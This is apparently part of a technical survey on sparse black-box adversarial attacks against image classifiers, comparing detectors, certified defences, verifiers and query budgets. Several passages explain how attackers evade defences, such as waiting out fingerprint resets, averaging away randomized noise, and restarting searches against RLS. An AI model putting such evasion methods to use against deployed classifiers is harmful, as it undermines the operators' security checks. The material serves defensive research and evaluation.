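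Other researchers have also got past Blacklight. Feng and colleagues published an adaptive method called OARS in 2023. Lee and colleagues tested it with two dense, label-only attacks on 20 ImageNet pictures. The last column gives the success rate against the first stage of the new detector alone.

| Attack | Queries with no defence | Success against Blacklight | Average queries against Blacklight | Success against the new detector |
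|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 20,000–24,000 | 35% | 23,075 | 0% |
| Boundary Attack | 30,000–35,000 | 55% | 41,073 | 0% |

HopSkipJump needed almost no extra queries to evade Blacklight, while Boundary Attack needed roughly 6,000 to 11,000. Neither attack succeeded on CIFAR-10. Lee and colleagues also evaded Blacklight with their own modified Boundary Attack, but give no success rate. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a detection rate of 0% for Blacklight against its dense, label-only attack.

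The new detector has a better record so far, but the evidence is limited. With 20 pictures, an attack success rate of 0% is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to 14%. Lee and colleagues also report no attack designed to disguise the trend in the scores that the second stage looks for.

It is unclear how well a sparse attacker could vary their queries to avoid detection. If every query can change at most 100 pixels, the attacker has few to spare for disguise. But only the final image has to meet that limit, so the attacker could change more pixels in earlier queries. The arithmetic for 100-pixel queries does not cover this case.

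### Accounts, resets and bans

An operator's rules determine how many useful answers an attacker gets, whatever the nominal query budget. If the operator bans an account after about 52 similar queries, an attack that uses its full budget of 5,000 queries needs about 97 accounts, but many sparse attacks would need only one. Sparse-RS needed a median of 25 queries against an undefended VGG when it could change up to 150 pixels, so half of its attacks would finish well before the first ban.

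The new detector has a similar weakness. It identified dense attacks after an average of 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet, and it cannot flag a sequence of fewer than 15 queries. It raises fewer false alarms than Blacklight but gives a fast attack more queries in which to succeed.

When all accounts share one query history, opening new accounts doesn't help the attacker, so the defence is limited mainly by how long the operator keeps the fingerprints. Li and colleagues suggest clearing them every day or two to save space. An attacker can then stop when Blacklight rejects a query and continue after the next reset. In their test on CIFAR-10, a dense HopSkipJump attack that did this needed an average of 1,121 queries over 1,092 resets, which would take about three years with daily resets.

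A sparse attack might take much less time. If Sparse-RS got one answer a day and otherwise performed as it did against undefended VGG, the median attack would take 25 days with 150 pixels and about three months with 50. Keeping fingerprints for twice as long would double both the wait and the storage.

Banning accounts is riskier than rejecting single queries because a user's chance of triggering a false alarm grows with each query. At a false-alarm rate of 0.37% per image, a customer who submits 1,000 ordinary images has about a 98% chance of at least one false alarm, if false alarms are independent. Li and colleagues therefore recommend rejecting flagged queries without banning anyone. An honest user then loses an occasional answer, but someone who submits stills from a fixed camera could lose most of their answers.

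## Masking pixels and proving robustness to a few changed pixels

A defence that has survived every attack so far may still fail against a new one. Certified defences address this by proving, for a given image, that no change to k or fewer pixels can alter the predicted label. The largest k for which the proof works is the image's certified radius.

### Voting on masked copies

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, prove robustness to a few changed pixels by hiding most of the image. Their method makes many copies of an image with d pixels, keeps r randomly chosen pixels in each copy and masks the rest. A network classifies every copy, and the class with the most votes becomes the prediction. A sparse attack changes so few pixels that many copies contain none of them.

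The network trains on masked images, so its input must distinguish a masked pixel from a black one. Levine and Feizi therefore encode a grey value s as the pair (s, 1 − s), which makes black (0, 1) and white (1, 0), and they encode a masked pixel as (0, 0). Colour pixels get six values instead of three. An alternative method that Guang-He Lee and others published the same year replaces pixels with random values, so the input doesn't show which pixels are genuine. On MNIST handwritten digits, its median certified radius was 4 pixels, compared with 8 for masking.

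### The proof

Suppose an attacker changes k pixels. There are C(d, r) ways to choose the pixels that a copy keeps, and C(d − k, r) of them avoid every changed pixel. The chance that a copy contains at least one changed pixel is therefore

Δ = 1 − C(d − k, r) / C(d, r).

A copy without changed pixels is identical to a copy of the original image, so it gets the same vote. At worst, every other copy switches its vote away from the winning class, whose share then falls by Δ. If p is the winner's share on the original image, the winner keeps its majority whenever

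p > ½ + Δ.

An MNIST image has d = 784 pixels. With r = 45 and k = 8, the ratio of the two counts is 739/784 × 738/783 × … × 732/777 ≈ 0.622, so Δ is about 0.378 and the winner needs 87.8% of the votes. The table gives the same calculation for other values of k.

| Changed pixels, k | Copies containing a changed pixel | Share the winner needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7% | 55.7% |
| 4 | 21.1% | 71.1% |
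| 8 | 37.8% | 87.8% |
| 11 | 48.0% | 98.0% |
| 12 | 51.1% | over 100% |

Even a unanimous vote cannot certify robustness to 12 changed pixels, because more than half of the copies would contain at least one of them. For small r, the limit is roughly 0.69 · d/r changed pixels, however good the network is.

There are too many copies, C(d, r), to classify them all, so Levine and Feizi classify 10,000 random ones to estimate the share that get the most common label, and use a lower bound on that share that holds with 95% confidence. If the classifier labels 9,600 of them "3", the bound is about 95.7%. This is above the 94.8% needed to certify 10 changed pixels but below the 98.0% needed for 11, so the certified radius is 10.

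### Certified radii and lost accuracy

Keeping more pixels makes each copy easier to classify, but also more likely to contain a changed pixel. The table shows some of Levine and Feizi's results, and its last column gives the limit that follows from the formula. The median is over all test images, with misclassified ones counted as below zero.

| Dataset | Pixels kept, r | Clean accuracy | Median certified radius | Largest possible radius |
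|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45 | 96.72% | 8 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 | 78.25% | 7 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 150 | 85.22% | 4 | 4 |
| ImageNet | 500 | 52.75% | 0 | 69 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 61.00% | 16 | 34 |
| ImageNet | 2,000 | 62.50% | 11 | 17 |

Without masking, similar networks classify 93.02% of CIFAR-10 images and 76.15% of ImageNet images correctly. So masking lowers accuracy by about 15 percentage points on both datasets, using the settings that give the largest median radius and, among those, the best accuracy.

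The ImageNet medians are low mainly because the network misclassifies so many images. Among the 61% that it certifies for the correct class with r = 1,000, the median radius is 33, one below the limit. A better network could therefore certify a larger share of images but could hardly increase their radius. To certify an image against 100 changed pixels, the largest budget in the tests of adversarial training and random noise, each copy would have to keep fewer than 350 of its 50,176 pixels. Accuracy had already fallen to 52.75% when each copy kept 500.

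### Why more queries do not help, and where the guarantee stops

No change within the certified radius can alter the majority vote over all possible copies of the image, so an attacker cannot find one that does, even with a million queries or access to the network's weights. *RRISE* (2026) makes the same point about the dense, l2 version of this method, whose guarantee holds whatever the source of the change.

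The proof concerns the vote over all possible copies, but the operator counts only a sample, and the classifier abstains if that sample is too close to call. In the worst case, an attacker who uses the whole certified radius leaves the winner with just over 50% of the full vote. With two classes in contention and 10,000 sampled copies, a test at the 5% level needs roughly 5,100 votes for the winner, so the classifier would usually abstain. An attacker who only wants to stop the service from recognising a picture can therefore succeed within the certified radius.

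When the vote is nearly tied, an attacker can also get a wrong label by repeating the query, as with any classifier that draws fresh noise each time. Repetition helps much less when the winning label has a large lead. If that label has 99% of the votes on the original MNIST image, it keeps at least 61% after 8 pixels are changed. To lose its majority in a sample of 10,000 votes, its count would have to be more than 20 standard deviations below the expected value.

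The estimated lower bound also has up to a 5% chance per image of being too high, making the certificate wrong. Taking more samples can reduce this risk. When Levine and Feizi used 100,000 copies and 99.9% confidence on MNIST and ImageNet, the risk fell to at most 0.1% per image and the median radii stayed the same.

The guarantee does not apply to attacks that change more pixels than the certified radius. Half of the test images have a radius at or below the median, so many remain uncertified at the pixel budgets attackers use.

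### A sparse attack on the masked classifier

Levine and Feizi also attacked their MNIST classifier with the Pointwise attack, which Schott and colleagues published in 2019. This decision-based attack starts from a misclassified, noisy version of the image and restores pixels as long as the label stays wrong. The test was sparse and static, and used 275 images, with ten restarts per image and 10,000 masked copies per query. Levine and Feizi counted an abstention as a successful attack.

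The table shows the median number of pixels the attack had to change. All figures except the last row come from Schott and colleagues.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Median pixels changed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional network | 99.1% | 9 |
| The same type of network on black-and-white input | 98.5% | 11 |
| Adversarially trained on dense l-infinity attacks | 98.8% | 4 |
| Schott and colleagues' defence, based on generative models | 99.0% | 16.5 |
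| The same defence on black-and-white input | 99.0% | 22 |
| Masking, r = 45 | 96.7% | 31 |

The attack had to change 31 pixels to fool the masked classifier, almost four times the median certified radius of 8. The proof assumes that a single changed pixel in a copy is enough to change its vote, but a real network can often still recognise the digit from the other 44 pixels. With 31 changed pixels, about 85% of the copies contain at least one of them.

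The smallest successful attack on a typical image therefore changes between 9 and 31 pixels, and a better search might lower the upper figure. A score-based attacker would be well placed to run that search if the service returned the vote shares. With 10,000 copies, the sampling error in each share has a standard deviation of at most half a percentage point, so masking obscures the scores much less than a defence that adds noise to a single prediction.

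The two rows for black-and-white input show the effect of a simple filter that reduces each pixel's colour depth to one bit. No change to the attack is mentioned for these models, so this is best treated as a static test. The filter raised the ordinary network's median by only 2 pixels, probably because rounding does not remove extreme changes.

### Tighter bounds

The rule p > ½ + Δ treats every vote against the winner as a vote for one rival. *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2020) bounds each class's share of the vote separately, so the winner is safe if its lead over the runner-up exceeds 2Δ.

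Suppose r = 45 and "3" gets 80% of the votes on an MNIST image, while the runner-up, "8", gets 5%. Ignoring sampling error, the majority rule tolerates a Δ of up to 0.30, which certifies 6 pixels. The gap rule tolerates up to 0.375, which certifies 7.

In tests on 500 images from each dataset, this raised the share of images classified correctly and certified against 5 changed pixels from 61.0% to 63.6% on CIFAR-10, and from 58.6% to 60.8% on ImageNet. Jia and colleagues also prove that the same vote shares cannot guarantee a larger radius without more information about the network. Further progress therefore requires a different way of choosing the copies, or a proof that uses the network's internals.

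### Giving each network its own pixels

*Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) replaces the random copies with a fixed division of the image. Its method, feature partition aggregation, assigns each pixel to exactly one of T small networks. Each network trains and votes using only its own pixels, so changing one pixel can alter at most one vote.

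If 39 of 60 networks vote for "3" and 12 for "8", the gap is 27. Each changed pixel can move one vote from "3" to "8", which narrows the gap by 2. After 13 such changes "3" still leads by 26 votes to 25, so the certified radius is 13. Hammoudeh and Lowd increase many certified radii by adding a second round of voting, in which every network chooses between the two leading classes, so networks that first voted for another class also count.

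The table compares the methods at the settings with the largest median radius and gives clean accuracy in brackets. The figures for Jia and colleagues' bounds come from tests by Hammoudeh and Lowd, who also chose new values of r.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Levine and Feizi | 8 (96.7%) | 7 (78.3%) |
| Jia and colleagues | 10 (93.1%) | 10 (64.7%) |
| Hammoudeh and Lowd | 12 (87.2%) | 13 (62.4%) |

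Feature partition aggregation gained part of its increase in radius by giving up accuracy. But at an equal median radius of 10, it was still more accurate than random masking on CIFAR-10 (75.0% against 64.7%). It reached the larger radius of 13 with 115 networks, each given about nine pixels spread evenly across the image.

Because the division is fixed rather than sampled, the same image always gets the same vote, with no failure probability and no need to abstain. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took about 7 milliseconds, compared with 5.4 seconds for random masking with 100,000 copies. Training took about ten times as long on one machine. Hammoudeh and Lowd did not test ImageNet.

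With 180 networks, the method certified 41.6% of CIFAR-10 images against any 24 changed pixels, whether scattered or arranged in patches. This figure is a guaranteed minimum. The adversarially trained sTRADES kept 46.7% accuracy against two small patches, but that is an upper bound because a stronger attack could lower it.

Pal, Vidal and Sulam (2024), in *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization*, replace voting with a set of learned boxes. Each box has a label and an allowed range for every pixel, and the classifier chooses the box with the fewest pixels out of range. Changing one pixel alters each box's count by at most 1, so it narrows the gap between two boxes by at most 2. A gap of 27 between the best box and the best box with another label therefore certifies the prediction against 13 changed pixels. The median certified radius was 13 pixels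 on MNIST and 22 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, where random masking reached 16. Pal and colleagues report that such boxes are hard to learn for more complicated images.

### Proofs for an unmodified network

Recent work has also improved verifiers, programs that try to prove that an ordinary network's label for one image cannot change when a few pixels are changed. Verification doesn't reduce accuracy, because it leaves the network unchanged. It is difficult because there are so many cases to cover. An MNIST image has about 2.4 trillion possible sets of 5 pixels.

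*Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) reduces the number of checks needed by checking larger sets of pixels. For example, if no change to a set of 40 pixels can alter the predicted label, then no change to any 5 of those pixels can either. The verifier uses enough large sets that every group of 5 pixels in the image falls within at least one of them, and it splits any set for which the proof fails.

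Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) tighten the check on each set in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*. A verifier can replace the network with a simpler linear function that never overstates the margin. To find that function's lowest value after k pixels change, the verifier takes its value on the original image and subtracts the k largest reductions that single pixels can cause. If the result is positive, the label cannot change. On the hardest test cases, this made the earlier verifier 1.24 to 7.07 times faster.

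*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) splits the problem more flexibly, by requiring some changed pixels to lie in a chosen set and letting the rest lie anywhere. With 5 changed pixels, its verifier settled 87.2% of the candidate cases for fully connected networks and 85.9% for convolutional ones. The best earlier method, which uses Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen's bounds, settled 42.5% and 61.4%.

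Deng and colleagues' verifier took an average of 75 seconds per case for the fully connected networks and 151 seconds for the convolutional ones, on images from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. At that speed, an operator could use it to audit a small classifier before release, but not to check each query as it arrives. Verification also doesn't make the network any less vulnerable, so if a proof fails because a successful attack exists, the operator still needs a defence.

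## How the query budget shapes the result

A certified radius holds however many queries the attacker sends, but accuracy measured under attack applies only to the pixel budget and query budget used in the test. A measurement at one pair of budgets doesn't show how steeply accuracy falls when the attacker can change more pixels or send more queries.

Vo and colleagues measured enough points on ImageNet to show the shape of this surface. They ran BruSLeAttack against a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, both undefended. These are the success rates for untargeted attacks on 500 images.

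| Pixels changed | ResNet-50, 1,000 queries | ResNet-50, 5,000 queries | Transformer, 1,000 queries | Transformer, 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (0.04%) | 58.8% | 72.4% | 31.2% | 46.7% |
| 40 (0.08%) | 77.4% | 90.8% | 50.6% | 74.6% |
| 80 (0.16%) | 89.4% | 98.4% | 68.6% | 90.0% |
| 100 (0.2%) | 92.2% | 98.6% | 73.0% | 92.6% |

An attacker can partly make up for a shortage of pixels with extra queries. Against the transformer, 40 pixels and 5,000 queries do about as well as 100 pixels and 1,000 queries. Whether extra pixels or extra queries help more depends on the starting point. At 1,000 queries, an attacker with 20 pixels gains more from doubling the pixels than from having five times the queries, while one with 40 pixels gains more from the extra queries.

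### How long the transformer holds out

When the attack can change 100 pixels, the transformer's lead over ResNet-50 shrinks from 19.2 percentage points at 1,000 queries to 6.0 at 5,000, so most of its early lead existed only because the attack needed more queries to succeed. With 20 pixels, the lead falls only slightly over the same range, from 27.6 points to 25.7. A tester who tried only one pixel budget could therefore have concluded either that the lead mostly disappears with more queries or that it lasts.

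Targeted attacks take longer. For these, Vo and colleagues used 200 images with five target classes each.

| Queries | ResNet-50, 200 pixels (0.4%) | Transformer, 200 pixels (0.4%) | ResNet-50, 500 pixels (1%) | Transformer, 500 pixels (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 57.3% | 26.0% | 88.6% | 56.8% |
| 6,000 | 69.4% | 37.3% | 94.2% | 72.4% |
| 8,000 | 77.3% | 43.9% | 96.8% | 81.3% |
| 10,000 | 82.7% | 49.0% | 97.7% | 86.8% |

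As the query budget rises from 4,000 to 10,000, the transformer's lead shrinks from 31.8 points to 10.9 when the attack can change 500 pixels, but grows slightly when it can change 200.

The more resistant transformer is also slightly more accurate on unaltered images, classifying 77.91% correctly compared with 76.15% for ResNet-50. Vo and colleagues suggest that a few pixels matter less to a transformer because parts of it attend to the whole image from the earliest layers. Zheng and colleagues, who used dense attacks, also found transformers harder to attack than ResNet-50 and attribute this to smoother decision boundaries. The networks also differ in size and training, so neither comparison isolates the cause.

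How well a model resists image corruption is a poor guide to how well it resists sparse attacks. Vo and colleagues also attacked a ResNet-50 that other researchers had trained on stylised images. This model copes better than the ordinary ResNet-50 with several kinds of corruption. With a budget of 100 pixels and 5,000 queries, the untargeted attack succeeded on 98.4% of images, almost the same as for the ordinary version.

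Whether a query budget is large depends on the image size. On CIFAR-10, a targeted BruSLeAttack with 20 pixels reached a success rate of 90.24% in 500 queries. On ImageNet, the attack needed 4,000 queries to reach a similar rate against ResNet-50, even with 500 pixels.

### Telling delay from robustness

A success curve tends to flatten as it rises because fewer images are left to break. A more useful measure is the share of the remaining images that each further batch of queries breaks.

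In the targeted test with 500 pixels, 43.2% of attacks on the transformer had not yet succeeded after 4,000 queries. The next three batches of 2,000 queries broke 36%, 32% and 29% of the cases that remained before each batch, leaving 13.2% unbroken at 10,000 queries. The search was still making good progress when it stopped, so a larger budget would probably have broken many of these.

In the untargeted test with 20 pixels, by contrast, the attack succeeded on 31.2% of images in the first 1,000 queries, but each further 1,000 succeeded on only 9%, 6%, 5% and 4% of the remaining images. If the rate had stayed at 31.2%, the total success rate would have reached 85% at 5,000 queries instead of 46.7%. Either some images are much harder to attack than others, or the search gets stuck. Zheng and colleagues found large differences between images in dense attacks, where images far from the decision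 boundary took more queries under a range of methods.

A white-box attack can help distinguish between these explanations. Croce and colleagues compared a version of Sparse-RS that searches for a square patch with a white-box patch attack on the same undefended networks. With 50,000 queries and a patch of 40 by 40 pixels, the targeted black-box attack succeeded on 55.6% of images against ResNet-50, while the white-box attack succeeded on 94.8%. At least 39% of the images therefore had a working patch that the black-box search did not find.

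For untargeted patches of 20 by 20 pixels, the success rates were much closer, at 79.5% with 10,000 black-box queries and 82.2% with white-box access. More queries might still raise the black-box rate, but the white-box result gives little reason to expect a large gain.

### A flat curve that does not show robustness

Dashtbani and colleagues' defence, RLS, multiplies the logits by a random number. They report success rates at four query budgets for RLS and several other defences.

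| Defence | 1,000 queries | 2,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLS (0.5, 10) | 51.30% | 53.22% | 54.32% | 56.41% |
| RLS (0.5, 100) | 40.8% | 41.2% | 41.8% | 43.37% |
| RLS (0.5, 1000) | 44.5% | 44.5% | 44.5% | 46.17% |
| Input noise, 0.01 | 76.10% | 79.10% | 81.80% | 86.39% |
| Input noise, 0.02 | 65.40% | 67.90% | 68.50% | 73.59% |
| Feature noise | 61.70% | 63.70% | 65.70% | 68.95% |
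| Logit noise | 62.20% | 63.00% | 64.30% | 67.05% |
| AAA, sine curve | 44.0% | 44.3% | 44.5% | 46.21% |

The paper doesn't name the attack, but this is probably a dense, static test, because the last column is close to the paper's results for the dense Square Attack on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 and far from its results for the sparse BruSLeAttack. With only 10 pixels, BruSLeAttack succeeded on 98.43% of CIFAR-10 images against the weaker input noise.

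Dashtbani and colleagues conclude that RLS provides "genuine robustness" rather than merely postponing successful attacks. At RLS's widest range, the success rate does not change between 1,000 and 5,000 queries. The 1.7-point rise at 10,000 queries is doubtful, because the mean number of queries per success increases only from 57 to 90, and any new success must have taken more than 5,000 queries. If both means came from the same run on the same images, the success rate could have risen by at most 0.3 points. The last column may come from a separate run, or may leave out images that the model had already misclassified.

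But a stuck search would also produce a flat curve, and there is good reason to think the search was stuck. RLS does not change the predicted label, so the adversarial examples that Square Attack found for every image on the undefended network are still misclassified when the defence is in place.

To see why further queries achieve so little, suppose every candidate has the same true margin. The attack then accepts a candidate only if RLS draws a smaller multiplier than on any earlier query, and the chance of this on the nth query is 1/n. On average, the attack accepts about 7.5 candidates in the first 1,000 queries and only 2.3 in the next 9,000. Real candidates have different margins, but at the widest range the multiplier can vary far more than the margin does.

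Results from dense, adaptive attacks support this explanation, since averaging raised the success rate against the same RLS setting to 73.24%. AAA's sine defence has an equally flat curve, but Pendulum succeeded against it on 81.42% of images.

### Why mean query counts mislead

According to Dashtbani and colleagues, Square Attack needs an average of 115 queries per success against an undefended ResNet-18 and 92 against RLS at its widest range. The lower average covers only the 43.05% of images on which the attack succeeded. It leaves out those on which the attack used 10,000 queries and failed, so it does not show that RLS made the attack faster.

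Charging each failure the full budget corrects this. For RLS at its widest range, the mean per attacked image is

0.4305 × 92 + 0.5695 × 10,000 ≈ 5,735 queries.

The same correction changes the picture for sparse attacks. All the tests below are static and have a budget of 10,000 queries.

| Test | Defence | Success rate | Mean queries per success | Mean queries per attacked image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
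| Dense Square Attack, CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 | None | 100% | 115 | 115 |
| | Input noise, 0.01 | 89.84% | 310 | 1,294 |
| | RLS (0.5, 10) | 59.85% | 735 | 4,455 |
| | RLS (0.5, 1000) | 43.05% | 92 | 5,735 |
| Sparse BruSLeAttack, 100 pixels, ImageNet ResNet-50 | None | 100% | 425 | 425 |
| | Input noise, 0.02 | 70.95% | 525 | 3,277 |
| | RLS (0.5, 10) | 46.84% | 318 | 5,465 |
| | RLS (0.5, 1000) | 37.34% | 113 | 6,308 |

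Croce and colleagues include failed attacks in their query statistics for patches, counting each failure as the full budget of 10,000 queries. Their untargeted patch attack on VGG succeeded on 87.8% of images and used 2,160 queries on average. Failures contribute 1,220 queries to that average, and the successful attacks alone averaged about 1,070. The median over all images was 429.

The corrected mean also has a weakness, because it describes only an attacker who never gives up early. In the budget table, an attacker facing RLS at its widest range who stops at 1,000 queries uses about 580 queries per image, or 1,300 per success. Continuing to 10,000 raises the figure to about 11,700 per success and gains almost nothing, so a sensible attacker would abandon the image and try another.

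### Choosing the image and starting again

Some attackers can choose which image to use and need only one that works, but others have to alter a particular document.

The l2-trained ResNet-50 did best among the defended ImageNet models that Vo and colleagues tested, with an accuracy of 66.4% under the sparse, static BruSLeAttack with 100 pixels and 5,000 queries. If an attacker tries ten images and the outcomes are independent, the chance that all ten survive is

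0.664¹⁰ ≈ 1.7%.

On average, the attacker needs to try about three images, and the failed attempts use about 10,000 queries. For ten images to all survive with 95% probability, each would need a 99.5% chance of surviving. These figures assume that each image's survival is independent of the others, which is reasonable for unrelated pictures but not for successive frames of one video, which would tend to survive or fail together.

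The same formula applies to restarts only if each run's success is random. If each run had a 33.6% chance of success on any image, the attack would fail on only 1.7% of images after ten restarts. But if every run succeeds on the same 33.6% of images and no others, restarts don't help, and the attack still fails on 66.4%. A single run per image gives the same accuracy in both cases.

Even repeating an experiment may not settle the question if the paper reports only totals. Vo and colleagues repeated their 9,000 targeted CIFAR-10 attacks with new random colours, and the success rate barely changed. However, they do not report what share of the attacks succeeded at least once. With 10 pixels, it could be anywhere from 68% to nearly 100%.

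How an attacker uses a query budget can matter as much as its size. Croce and colleagues attacked two generative models for MNIST digits, built by Schott and colleagues, changing up to 12 pixels and using 50,000 queries per image. CornerSearch used all 50,000 in one run and raised the models' error rates to 29% and 28%. Sparse-RS split them into five runs of 10,000 and raised the rates to 55% and 51%. The test had only 100 images, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

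Restarts should be especially useful against RLS, because a new run discards the misleadingly low margin that blocked the old one. An attacker could replace one run of 10,000 queries with ten runs of 1,000. If each run independently had a 44.5% chance of success, the dense attack would succeed on 99.7% of images. The true figure would be lower if every run fails on some images. Dashtbani and colleagues report no test with restarts, although restarts would require no extra queries and no change to the search.

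### What the queries cost

Commercial vision services usually charge by the image, so the price of an attack grows in proportion to its queries. At an illustrative price of $1 per 1,000 images, 5,000 queries would cost $5 and 10,000 would cost $10. Attacking ten images with up to 5,000 queries each would cost at most $50. BruSLeAttack's successful attacks on Google's service took between 99 and about 3,800 queries, or about 10 cents to $3.80 at that price.

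Such amounts would deter few attackers. Averaging costs more, at $136 for 136 submissions of each of 1,000 candidates, but this is still cheap if the attacker has something valuable to gain. Time may be a tighter limit. Each candidate depends on the previous answer, so 10,000 queries at half a second each take about 83 minutes. An attacker can shorten the wait by working on several images at once, unless the operator limits or blocks similar queries.

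### Why defended models still fail within the budget

Some defended models fail because their training covered the wrong kind of change. The l-infinity-trained ResNet-50, for example, kept only 11.8% accuracy under the sparse, static BruSLeAttack with 100 pixels. Other defences falsify the scores but leave enough information for the search to continue. Against one such defence, RLS (0.5, 10), the same attack with 300 pixels still succeeded on 73.42% of ImageNet images. If a defence relies on fresh noise, the attacker can average it out. In Nguyen and colleagues' dense, adaptive test, this cut the accuracy of a VGG-19 with input noise from 27.1% to 3.2%.

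Finally, some images are so easy to attack that the attack succeeds before the defence has had much effect. With RLS at its widest range, the sparse, static BruSLeAttack with 100 pixels succeeded on 37.34% of ImageNet images, using an average of 113 queries. At least half of those successes must have taken no more than 226 queries, since the average would otherwise be higher. Cutting the query budget from 10,000 to 1,000 would prevent very few of them.
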